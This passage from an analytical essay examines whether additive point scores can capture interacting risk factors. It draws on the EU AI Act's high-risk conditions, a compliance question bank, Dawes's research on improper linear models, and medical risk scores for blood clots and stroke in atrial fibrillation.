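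This objection is convincing against sums and averages but weaker against a maximum rule. Australia's method also prevents good data protection from offsetting discrimination, and it still gives officials the single level they need to decide who must approve what. Mantelero's model gives a profile, which he suggests displaying as a radial graph. If one system poses a very high risk to one right and another poses a high risk to four, the model doesn't rank them.

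The model also doesn't combine effects across rights. If a wrong decision stops someone's benefits, it may affect their property, health and family life at once, and each loss can make the others harder to bear. Three separate ratings of medium could understate the overall harm to that person even if each is accurate. The graph shows the ratings side by side, but readers have to work out for themselves how the harms affect each other.

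### Legal conditions instead of points

The AI Act sorts systems into four groups. It prohibits some practices, imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency about certain others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 revision kept this definition. But lawmakers decided in advance which kinds of use are dangerous, so a company finds its category by checking whether its system meets the conditions, not by calculating a score.

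A system can enter the high-risk category by two routes. The first concerns product safety. Under the text that the EU adopted in 2024, the system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must also require an outside safety check of that product.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 6(3) of the 2024 text exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, and connects this to four limited kinds of task: doing a narrow procedural job, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing material for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance,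 health or finances.

| Use on the list? | Limited task and no significant risk? | Profiles people? | High-risk by this route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No |
| Yes | No | Either | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The effect of profiling therefore depends on the other answers. It changes this classification only for systems on the list, where it makes an otherwise exempt system high-risk. Software that only converts job applications into a standard format could be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the applicants' reliability.

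A short point sum could reproduce this particular rule by giving a listed use 2 points, profiling 1 point and failure to qualify as a limited, low-risk task 1 point, with a cut-off of 3. Like the earlier two-item checklist, the sum would stop working once someone added unrelated items. Written conditions avoid this problem because adding one doesn't change the others.

The newest prohibition in the Act is an even clearer case of an interaction. It concerns AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban on supplying such systems applies if the provider intends the system for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second case requires both factors, so a capable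 image generator with good safeguards stays legal, as does a system without those safeguards that can't produce the material.

Conditions can also put the same software in different categories depending on its use. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) mapped the rules for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. Writing before the 2026 revision, they found that a customer service agent usually has to meet transparency rules, but becomes high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent can process invoices without being high-risk, but becomes high-risk if it judges people's creditworthiness. The category depends on the field, the agent's actions and whose rights they affect, even if the underlying model is identical. In Australia, by contrast, officials should look carefully at uses such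 as recruitment and law enforcement, but those uses are not automatically high-risk.

The main weakness of this approach is that it covers only the combinations lawmakers wrote down. A use that isn't on the list doesn't become high-risk by raising many smaller concerns, and further problems don't change the category of a use that is listed. The benefits system from the earlier example would probably be high-risk because of its purpose alone, with or without frequent errors, missing review and slow appeals. The Act addresses such problems through its requirements, including human oversight for every high-risk system. This could work better than a score that someone has to get right first, but only for systems classed as high-risk.

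Whether a system is high-risk also depends on how "safety component" is defined. The 2026 revision narrowed the definition because lawmakers thought the old wording would make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Improving convenience or performance doesn't count as a safety function. A component not intended for safety can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

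The revision entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. The revision also delayed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists their new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Evidence about how well the high-risk categories work under enforcement is therefore at least a year away.

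### Counting compliant answers

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has to meet all the requirements that apply to it, but auditors who check this may still want a number. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) offers one. The researchers, mostly at Australia's national science agency, collected 245 questions about AI risks from official frameworks, standards and laws. They identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems in the Act and matched them with questions from the bank.

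The auditor answers each question with yes, no or not applicable. Every yes earns one point, and the total gives one of three results:

- 21 points: full compliance
- from a threshold T up to 20 points: partial compliance
- fewer than T points: non-compliance

Users choose T themselves. (The printed formula adds up only ten answers, but this looks like a misprint, since the results depend on a total of 21.)

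For full compliance, this sum works like a list of conditions, because a company must meet all 21 requirements. Below 21, meeting any requirement can fully make up for missing any other. A company that has only failed to register its system in a public database scores 20, and so does a company that only lacks protection against cyberattacks. If T is 18, 1,561 different sets of one, two or three failures all count as partial compliance.

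Some of those sets are much worse than others. Suppose a system has no human oversight and keeps no records. Nobody can step in when it makes a mistake or reconstruct the mistake afterwards. Having either safeguard would limit the damage from lacking the other. Yet the system scores 19, the same as one with incomplete user instructions and no database entry, because all 210 possible pairs of failures get the same score.

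"Not applicable" answers create another difficulty because Lee and colleagues exempt them from scoring but still require 21 points for full compliance. Taken literally, these rules limit a system to 20 points if one question doesn't apply, even if it meets every other requirement. Users would have to lower the 21-point maximum or count the exempt question as a yes.

Weighting every question equally also gives more weight to subjects with more questions. The full bank of 245 questions has 57 on accountability and four on contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision. An auditor who counted answers across the whole bank would give accountability 23% of the score and contestability less than 2%. Lee and colleagues don't propose this, and say that users can adjust the scoring, but anyone who builds a longer checklist from the bank will have to address this imbalance.

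The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking, and they recommend asking for evidence and measurements too. When they assessed the risks of eight research projects, they interviewed the teams and rated impact and probability on a three-by-three matrix instead of using the compliance sum. The sum only counts how many requirements a company has met. An auditor who reports 19 out of 21 should name the two that are missing, because the danger depends on which they are.

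## What the mathematics of sums allows and rules out

Officials chose the weights in the Canadian tool by judgement, without data on harm. Research on prediction suggests that this is a smaller problem than it sounds. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few sensible factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes about as well as statistically fitted weights do, and better than experts who combine the same facts in their heads.

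### Why rough weights often work

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports five comparisons that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. In each, judges predicted an outcome from a short list of scores, and Dawes and Corrigan applied several additive formulas to the same scores. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

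| Outcome | Judges, average | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
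| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given | 0.97 |

A computer drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each example. Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the sign of each weight, so a factor they expected to raise the outcome always had a positive weight. The formulas still matched or beat the average judge.

Equal weights predicted new cases better than fitted weights for both groups of students, but clearly worse for the psychiatric patients. Sample size probably explains much of this difference. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal ones. The Illinois data had nine students per factor, and the psychiatric data had 78 patients per factor.

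Weights matter little because different weightings of the same items produce similar totals. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation is higher if X and Y tend to occur together. So a designer who gives 4 points to a question that should get 2 may not change the ranking much.

Choosing the questions matters more. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on those features did. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

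Dawes also recommends rough weights when nobody can measure the outcome, which is the position AI assessors are in today. His example is graduate admissions, where a university would like to predict applicants' long-term professional success but has no good measure of it. Equal weights can also help when people disagree about what matters most. Dawes describes a dispute over ammunition for the Denver police, in which policymakers cared about stopping an armed person, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders, but could not agree on weights. Two researchers weighted the three equally, combined them with ballistics experts' ratings, and found a bullet that was both more effective and less likely to injure than the standard one, and the city accepted it. Dawes adds that every weighting would have picked one of the same eight bullets, because each of the others had a rival that was at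 least as good on both effectiveness and harm, and better on at least one.

All this depends on what Dawes calls conditional monotonicity, which means that a higher value on each factor predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other factors. Many checklist items probably satisfy this condition, but not all. For example, automatic shutdown makes a warehouse robot safer but could make hospital ventilator software more dangerous, so no fixed number of points suits both.

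Interactions that satisfy the condition may reduce a sum's accuracy only slightly. In the ellipse experiment, each ellipse's value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, yet the plain sum i + j + k had a correlation of 0.97 with that value and explained 94% of the variance. Evidence that two risks interact therefore does not show that a sum predicts badly.

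These results may not carry over to AI checklists that add raw points. Dawes and Corrigan standardised their factors before adding them, so that each varied by the same amount. Without that step, a yes/no item that applies to 1% of systems would need about five times as many points as one that applies to half of them to have the same influence on the ranking.

The other reason is that a correlation gives little information about errors at a cut-off. Remus and Jenicke made a related objection in 1978, arguing that the comparison ignored the consequences of wrong decisions. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with 20 places wants the best 20 applicants, so it only needs a good ranking. That is a fair answer for universities, but an impact assessment has to assign each system a level without comparing it to others, and a formula with a good overall correlation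 can still put the most dangerous combination on the wrong side of a cut-off.

### When the dangerous combination is rare

How well a sum fits an interaction depends on how common the factors are. In the extreme case, harm occurs exactly when factors A and B are both present. Suppose each factor is present with probability p, independently of the other, and is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent.

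1. Harm has probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²).
2. Among systems with A, harm has probability p, because B must be present too. Among systems without A it has probability 0. A therefore raises the average risk by p, and so does B.
3. The best-fitting sum is predicted risk = p(A + B) − p².
4. Each factor has a variance of p(1 − p). With a weight of p it contributes p² × p(1 − p), so the two together contribute 2p³(1 − p).
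5. Dividing this by the variance of harm gives the share that the sum explains, which simplifies to 2p ÷ (1 + p).

With the same rule for harm, the sum explains 67% of the variance when each factor is present half the time, 18% when each is present 10% of the time, and 2% when each is present 1% of the time.

When each factor occurs in 10% of systems, the best-fitting sum predicts a 19% risk for systems with both factors, although harm is certain for them. It also predicts a 9% risk for systems with just one factor, which are safe. Systems with one factor dominate the fit because they are 18 times as common as systems with both.

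With only two items, the sum still separates harmful systems from safe ones perfectly. Every harmful system totals 2 and every safe one totals less, so the AUC is 1 even when the sum explains only 2% of the variance. The low percentages apply when someone treats the total as proportional to risk. A designer who only needs a cut-off does not have this problem until the list gets longer.

Unreliable answers make an interaction less visible. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, considered harm-like outcomes that occur only when two measurements are both high. With perfect measurement, the boundary between cases with and without the outcome has a sharp corner. As measurement error grows, the best boundary becomes a curve and eventually nearly a straight line, the kind of boundary a sum produces.

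The same thing happens with yes/no answers. Suppose A and B are each present half the time, and assessors record each one correctly 80% of the time. The best sum of the recorded answers explains 24% of the variance in harm, and the best formula explains 28%. The sum therefore captures 85% of the variance that any formula could explain, compared with 67% when the answers are perfect. Errors weaken the evidence about the combination more than the evidence about A or B alone, because both answers have to be right.

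This is a good argument for adding up unreliable answers, but it doesn't mean that the harm itself is additive. In the example, even the best formula would leave 72% of the variance unexplained. Checking the answers would help far more than changing the scoring rule, and the interaction would matter more once the answers were accurate.

### How other items dilute a combination

Suppose a checklist has five yes/no items, each worth one point, and only two of them, A and B, affect this harm. Of the 32 possible profiles of answers, eight include both A and B.

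| Cut-off | Profiles flagged | Harmful profiles caught, out of 8 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No cut-off works well. A cut-off of 2 flags every harmful profile, but more than two thirds of the profiles it flags are harmless. A cut-off of 4 misses half the harmful profiles, because A and B contribute only two points and the rest must come from irrelevant items.

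Counting profiles treats them all as equally common, which makes the higher cut-offs look better than they are. If each item is present in 10% of systems, independently of the others, a system with A and B rarely has two more items, so a cut-off of 4 catches only 2.8% of harmful systems. A cut-off of 2 still catches all of them, but only 12% of the systems it flags are harmful.

Better weights solve the problem. A and B could be worth 4 points each and the other items 1 point each, with a cut-off of 8. A system with both factors then scores at least 8, and a system with only one scores at most 4 + 3 = 7. So a point sum can detect a combination, even on a list with irrelevant items.

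The solution becomes awkward on a long list. With 63 other items worth one point each, A and B need 64 points each and the cut-off has to be 128. Together they account for 67% of the maximum score. A system with A and all 63 other problems would score 127 and would not be flagged. The designer has in effect used the points to write a trigger rule for one pair, and the other items can no longer affect which systems get flagged. That may be acceptable if A and B are the only route to serious harm, but an impact assessment usually has to cover several routes.

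### A rule that no weights can express

A sum can represent some rules about combinations exactly. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives the example of a student who must pass at least three of four subjects. Scoring one point per subject passed, with a cut-off of 3, reproduces this rule because any three subjects are enough. A sum can fail when the rule depends on which items occur together.

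Consider four possible problems with an AI system:

- A: it makes decisions without human review.
- B: nobody can reverse its decisions.
- C: it holds medical records.
- D: its security is weak.

An assessor wants to flag systems with A and B, because mistakes become permanent, and systems with C and D, because records may leak. The assessor does not want to flag a system with only A and C, which makes reversible decisions and protects its records, or one with only B and D, which has human review and holds no medical records.

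Let the four items have weights a, b, c and d, and let t be the cut-off. The two dangerous pairs must reach it:

- a + b ≥ t
- c + d ≥ t

The two acceptable pairs must stay below it:

- a + c < t
- b + d < t

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d < 2t. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and cut-off satisfies all four lines.

The proof holds for negative or fractional weights and for any cut-off. Converting the total to a risk with a rising curve doesn't help, because the curve keeps the totals in the same order. More data wouldn't help either, because the obstacle remains however accurately the weights are estimated.

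*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) states the general theorem behind this example: weights and a cut-off can express a yes/no rule if and only if the rule is "asummable". A rule is asummable if no group of flagged profiles contains the same items in total as an equally large group of unflagged profiles, with repeats allowed. Here the flagged profiles AB and CD together contain each item once, and so do the unflagged profiles AC and BD, so no weights will work.

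A sum can still come close. Weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 with a cut-off of 4 classify 15 of the 16 possible profiles correctly. The only error is to miss one of the two dangers, C and D together, when neither A nor B is present. This would look excellent on most overall measures of accuracy, but if systems with medical records and weak security are common, that one profile could include most of the real harm.

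The four problems also satisfy Dawes's condition in a weak sense, because adding another problem never makes a system safer. A checklist can therefore be unable to sort systems correctly even when every item points in the right direction.

A checklist can capture an interaction if its designer adds an item for the combination itself. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that a model is linear only relative to a fixed set of inputs. If "A and B" becomes one item and "C and D" another, the checklist can flag either pair by giving each item one point and setting the cut-off at 1. A sum with enough combination terms can express any yes/no rule in which extra problems never lower the rating, though some rules need terms that combine three or more items.

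### What the extra terms cost

Even with only two answers per question, the 65 risk questions in the Canadian tool allow 2,080 two-way interactions and 43,680 three-way interactions. A designer would have to learn from outcomes which ones to include, or choose a few on other grounds.

Learning interaction effects takes a lot of data. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitted weights for 65 separate items would need about 975 to 1,300 cases to improve on equal weights. Adding every pair of items makes 2,145 terms, which would need about 32,000 to 43,000 cases. AI assessors don't have enough cases even for the separate items. The rule comes from simpler problems, so these figures are only a rough guide.

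Interactions are also harder to estimate than single effects, term for term. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, starts from an experiment in which half of N people get a treatment and the people belong to two equally large groups. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the calculation goes as follows:

- The main effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is 2σ ÷ √N.
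- The interaction is the treatment effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It uses four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ ÷ √N.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, as when the treatment effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is then a quarter of the same ratio for the main effect. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

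A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. If it found the interaction significant, its estimate would on average be more than three times the true value. A designer who tested all 2,080 pairs at the usual 5% level could also expect about 104 false discoveries if no interactions existed. These problems are consistent with evidence, cited by Rohrer and Arslan in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, that claims about interactions replicate less often than others.

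The factor of 16 depends heavily on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman explains in a 2023 post about the figure. If the treatment effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the factor falls to 4. If the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, which is the pure interaction described earlier, estimating the interaction takes no more data than estimating the main effect. So the combinations that a sum handles worst can be the easiest to detect, at least for someone who already knows which pair to test.

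The factor of 16 assumes equal groups. If A and B each occur independently in 10% of systems, a register of 1,000 systems will contain only about ten with both. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect then takes 44 times the sample needed to detect the main effect, instead of 16 times. Gelman notes that the factor of 16 is about statistical power and does not generally apply to Bayesian methods or to regularised ones, which pull uncertain estimates towards zero.

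Suppose a study with 100 people in two groups has found an effect. According to the research blog Data Colada, researchers would need 800 people in four groups to find out whether a second factor weakens that effect by 70%.

Even a well-estimated interaction may not hold in the next batch of systems. Lin and colleagues compare a formula that includes a nonlinear pattern with one that leaves it out, assuming that the mix of inputs and the additive part of the relationship stay the same in the new setting. Under those assumptions, leaving the pattern out gives a lower average squared error if less than half of it carries over. Suppose the combination of A and B added 20 percentage points to the risk beyond their separate effects in past data, but adds only 8 among new systems. For new systems with both, a formula without the interaction gives a risk 8 points too low, and one with it gives a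 risk 12 points too high.

AI systems change quickly, so this is a serious argument for simple sums. It works less well against interactions with a known mechanism. Removing two redundant safeguards will be much worse than removing either one, in next year's systems as well as this year's. A pair of factors that only stood out among 2,080 pairs in one year's data deserves much less trust. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stable nonlinear patterns favour the more flexible formula, and that a sum can fail in the same way if the effect of a single factor changes.

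### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Not every interaction needs an extra term. As the lung cancer figures showed, whether two factors interact can depend on whether one adds risks or multiplies them. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate the general point in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a drive of 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h adds the same speed as going from 60 to 70 km/h, but the first change saves 30 minutes and the second saves about 14.

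In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) worked out which interactions can disappear in this way. In one hypothetical memory experiment, the chance of a correct answer falls faster in one condition than in another. This does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the chance of a correct answer is only an indirect measure of how much they remember, and the relationship between the two may be curved. Of the four possible relationships Loftus drew, two kept the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

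An interaction is removable if the effects become additive under some change of scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. For two factors with two levels each, Loftus found that only crossover interactions remain after every such change. Automatic shutdown is an example, because it lowers the risk for the robot and raises it for the ventilator, and no such change can turn a decrease into an increase.

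Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable interactions, which depend on the measurement scale, and nonremovable ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in a year's issues of a psychology journal and classed only four as nonremovable, two of them by eye because the articles did not report all the necessary tests. When they showed hypothetical results to 100 students and academics, only four recognised that a removable interaction depended on the scale.

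A checklist can accommodate a removable interaction, because the designer can set the points on the scale that makes the effects additive, as in the stroke score described earlier.

Suppose the risk is 1% with neither factor, 1% with either alone and 20% with both. No strictly monotonic change of scale can make this pure interaction additive, because each factor adds nothing alone but the two together raise the risk. If either factor alone raised the risk to 1.1%, however, a steep enough curve would make the effects additive. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such patterns borderline nonremovable, since the classification depends on proving that an effect is exactly zero.

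Questions with more than two possible answers can produce interactions that remain on every scale, even if every worse answer raises the risk. Loftus gives a hypothetical example with two factors that each have three levels, adapted here to risks.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer r | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Answer q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Answer p | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose points could put these nine risks in the right order. Since 70% is more than 65%, r + b must exceed q + c. Since 45% is more than 35%, q + a must exceed p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q leaves r + a > p + c. But the table has 50% for r with a and 55% for p with c, so the points would put them in the wrong order. If the 55% were 40%, the contradiction would disappear. This test, called double cancellation, uses the same method as the proof about A, B, C and D. Designers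 could apply it to experts' rankings of example systems before choosing weights.

Rohrer and Arslan show why the scale can still matter when an interaction is removable. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme cuts the quit rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The relative reduction is larger for remote workers (76% against 30%), but the absolute reduction is larger for on-site workers (13.9 percentage points against 3.4). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor the on-site workers, because that prevents about four times as many resignations per person mentored.

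Officials deciding where to put safeguards such as human reviewers need the absolute difference, as in the asbestos example, and points on a logarithmic scale could mislead them. Officials who only need to sort systems at a cut-off don't need that difference, as long as the totals put the systems in the right order.

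## Medical scores with and without interactions

Doctors also use point sums, and they can find out later which patients had a stroke or a blood clot. Researchers with access to hospital records can compare a sum with a formula that includes interactions, sometimes in hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody can do this yet for AI assessments, so the medical comparisons are the best available measure of what a sum loses by leaving out interactions. However, most of them start from much better weights than those of any AI checklist.

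### From coefficients to points

Most modern medical scores begin as a regression, an equation in which each risk factor has a coefficient, the amount it adds to the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. Statisticians then replace the coefficients with small whole numbers that a nurse can add up at the bedside. In *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, Nikolić, Ninković and colleagues (2026) did this for blood clots in the leg after surgery for a broken hip. They studied 2,241 patients at a Serbian hospital, 269 of whom had a clot.

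Their equation has twelve yes/no factors. They gave 2 points to four of them and 1 point to the other eight. The table shows six of the factors and the points each would get under the method used for the vascular surgery score.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Points in the score | Points by dividing and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) | 1.028 | 2.80 | 2 | 3 |
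| Age over 75 | 0.831 | 2.30 | 2 | 2 |
| Low albumin (a blood protein) | 0.644 | 1.90 | 2 | 2 |
| ASA grade of 3 or more (severe illness before surgery) | 0.591 | 1.81 | 2 | 1 |
| High C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) | 0.584 | 1.79 | 1 | 1 |
| High platelet count | 0.408 | 1.50 | 1 | 1 |

The ASA grade and C-reactive protein have almost the same coefficient, but the grade gets twice the points. Nikolić and colleagues used clinical judgement in close cases like this and favoured the ASA grade because guidelines already rely on it.

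The simplification made ranking only slightly less accurate. Among the patients used to fit the equation, the AUC was 0.83 for the equation and 0.81 for the points. Correcting for overfitting lowered these to 0.80 and 0.79. In 412 later patients, they were 0.82 and 0.81. So the points put one or two more pairs of patients out of every hundred in the wrong order. Neither version includes interactions, so the whole loss comes from the cruder weights. The small size of the loss fits Dawes's results on rough weights.

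A score can be less accurate for individual patients than its average performance suggests. A patient with high C-reactive protein, low blood pressure during surgery, a delay of more than 48 hours and a severe type of fracture scores 4, which is low risk. A patient with low albumin, a high ASA grade, a high platelet count and a large blood transfusion scores 6, which is moderate risk. But under the fitted equation, the first patient has slightly higher odds of a clot.

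Nikolić and colleagues never converted the totals to probabilities. They report only how often clots occurred in each band: 3.3% of low-risk patients, 11.7% of moderate-risk patients and 29.2% of high-risk patients. The printed equation doesn't fill the gap very well. It gives a patient with none of the twelve factors a risk of 3.9%, which is already above the observed rate for the whole low-risk band, so its constant is probably too high. (The comparison of the two patients' odds does not depend on the constant.)

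The score loses accuracy, but people use it consistently. When 42 doctors and nurses independently scored the same 50 patients, they agreed almost perfectly on the risk band, and each calculation took just under three minutes.

### Weights that change with age

The best-known scores whose designers decided a plain sum was not enough are the equations for heart disease and stroke. QRISK3, which British guidelines recommend for estimating ten-year risk, includes interactions between age and other risk factors. Julkunen and Rousu explain in *Machine learning for comprehensive interaction modelling improves disease risk prediction* that these factors' effects on cardiovascular disease can vary with age. SCORE2, the European counterpart, comes from 45 studies of 677,684 people, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. *Associations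 of genetic and infectious risk factors with coronary heart disease* notes that SCORE2 uses models specific to age and sex.

In a made-up example, smoking multiplies the risk by 2.4 at age 50 and by 1.2 at age 70. An equation without an age interaction uses 1.6 for everyone, which is too low at 50 and too high at 70.

| | Risk for a non-smoker | True risk for a smoker | Estimate with one fixed weight |
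|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Age 70 | 8% | 9.6% | 12.8% |

If doctors offer treatment at 10% risk, the fixed weight leads them to treat the older smoker and miss the younger one, who is actually at higher risk. The average estimate could still be about right, since the estimate is too low for the younger smoker and too high for the older one.

Designers had a reason to test age first because they already suspected that it mattered, but nobody has a hypothesis about how most pairs of risk factors interact.

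### Testing every pair

Julkunen and Rousu developed survivalFM, a method that estimates all pairwise interactions at once. It extends the Cox model, a standard regression for the time until something happens. The Cox model multiplies a baseline rate by the exponential of a weighted sum of the factors. For interactions, survivalFM gives each factor a short list of numbers and calculates the interaction of two factors by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the 65 risk questions in the Canadian tool, lists of five numbers would mean estimating 325 numbers, compared with 2,080 if every pair had its own weight.

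*Comprehensive interaction modeling with machine learning improves prediction of disease risk* (2025) reports tests of survivalFM on UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers, for nine diseases and several sets of predictors. Compared with the ordinary Cox model, survivalFM improved discrimination in 30.6% of the scenarios, the share of variation explained in 41.7%, and reclassification in 94.4%. If the published study kept the four sets of predictors from the 2024 preprint, that is 11, 15 and 34 of 36 scenarios.

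The gains in ranking were small. The preprint, which covered ten diseases, measured them with the C-index, a version of the AUC for the order in which people fall ill. In the scenarios where the improvement was statistically significant, the average gain was 0.005, meaning that about five more pairs of people in a thousand were ranked correctly. The preprint reported significant gains in 65% of scenarios, more than twice the share in the published version, which suggests that the result is sensitive to how the researchers ran the analysis.

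The preprint's 94.4% comes from an easier measure of reclassification, which counts how many people's estimates moved in the right direction, however slightly. A model can do well on it without moving many people across a cut-off that matters.

For type 2 diabetes, the strongest interaction was between two measures of blood sugar. High values of each predicted diabetes, but the interaction was negative, so having both raised the predicted risk by less than the sum of their separate effects. Julkunen and Rousu attribute this to the two tests partly measuring the same thing. In many of the other models, the benefit came from numerous small interactions, and survivalFM generally needed data from at least 50,000 people to do better than the ordinary model. It also found useful interactions among the QRISK3 factors beyond those involving age.

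Adding interactions to a model can improve its calibration. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found this for falls among 245,614 Scottish patients aged over 50. Their basic Cox model had 58 predictors, which form 1,653 pairs. They used a random forest, a flexible model, to select 221 promising interactions and added those to the Cox model.

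| Model | C-index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| 58 predictors, no interactions | 0.805 | 1.063 |
| 58 predictors and 221 interactions | 0.811 | 0.966 |
| Weak predictors removed, curves and interactions added | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Random forest | 0.820 | 1.142 |

The ideal slope is 1. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The slope was 0.034 away from the ideal with interactions, compared with 0.063 without them. The random forest ranked patients best but had the worst slope, so better ranking doesn't guarantee better estimates.

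These slopes describe all the patients together. Yan and colleagues don't report whether predictions became more accurate for the combinations their method identified, such as older people taking antipsychotic drugs. A missing interaction should cause the largest errors in those groups, and an average over 49,000 test patients could easily hide them.

### The stroke score that lost a point

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can produce clots that travel to the brain. Doctors use scores to help decide which patients should take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The most widely used score in Europe has been CHA2DS2-VASc. It extends the CHADS2 score described earlier by adding points for vascular disease, being 65 to 74 and being female, and it gives patients 75 or older 2 points for their age instead of 1.

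In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommended CHA2DS2-VA, a version of the score without the point for female sex. It called female sex an "age-dependent stroke risk modifier" rather than a risk factor in its own right. The ESC also reasoned that the point complicated practice for doctors and patients and left out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones.

CHA2DS2-VASc adds up points, so it gave the same extra point for being female to a healthy woman of 50 and to a woman of 80 with diabetes. Guidelines had dealt with this by setting a higher cut-off for women. The current American one, for example, supports anticoagulants from a score of 1 for men and 2 for women. The higher cut-off cancels out the extra point. The ESC acknowledges that doctors who followed the earlier guidelines were in effect already ignoring sex.

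So neither version represents the interaction. CHA2DS2-VA treats the effect of female sex as zero at every age, which is reasonable only if the effect in older women is small, as it seems to be. *Female Sex Is Not a Uniform Risk Factor in Atrial Fibrillation* (McGarvey, Lunn and colleagues, 2026) matched women with similar men in a database of over two million patients. Among people aged 75 and over who had no other risk factor on the list and took no anticoagulants, 0.78% of women and 0.62% of men had a stroke within a year, or one extra stroke for every 629 women. With one further risk factor, it was one for every 952. The researchers found no significant difference below age 75.

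This is weaker evidence of an interaction than it appears. McGarvey and colleagues tested each age group separately and did not test whether the effect of sex differed between the groups. Women's hazard ratio for stroke, which compares their rate with men's, was similar at 75 and over (1.24) and below 65 (1.20). The estimate for the younger women was not statistically significant because it was less precise. Only the 65 to 74 group looks different, with a hazard ratio of 0.91.

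Other large studies found the extra risk in different groups. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* used British records on 195,719 patients and found that women had more strokes than men only if they already scored 2 or more on the other factors. In *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA*, Lam, Romiti and colleagues (2025) followed 21,260 patients worldwide and saw a hint of the opposite age pattern, with more clots among younger women than younger men (p = 0.051). They saw no such interaction for stroke alone. It is discouraging that researchers with this much data, testing a single pair of factors chosen in advance, still disagree on the direction of the interaction.

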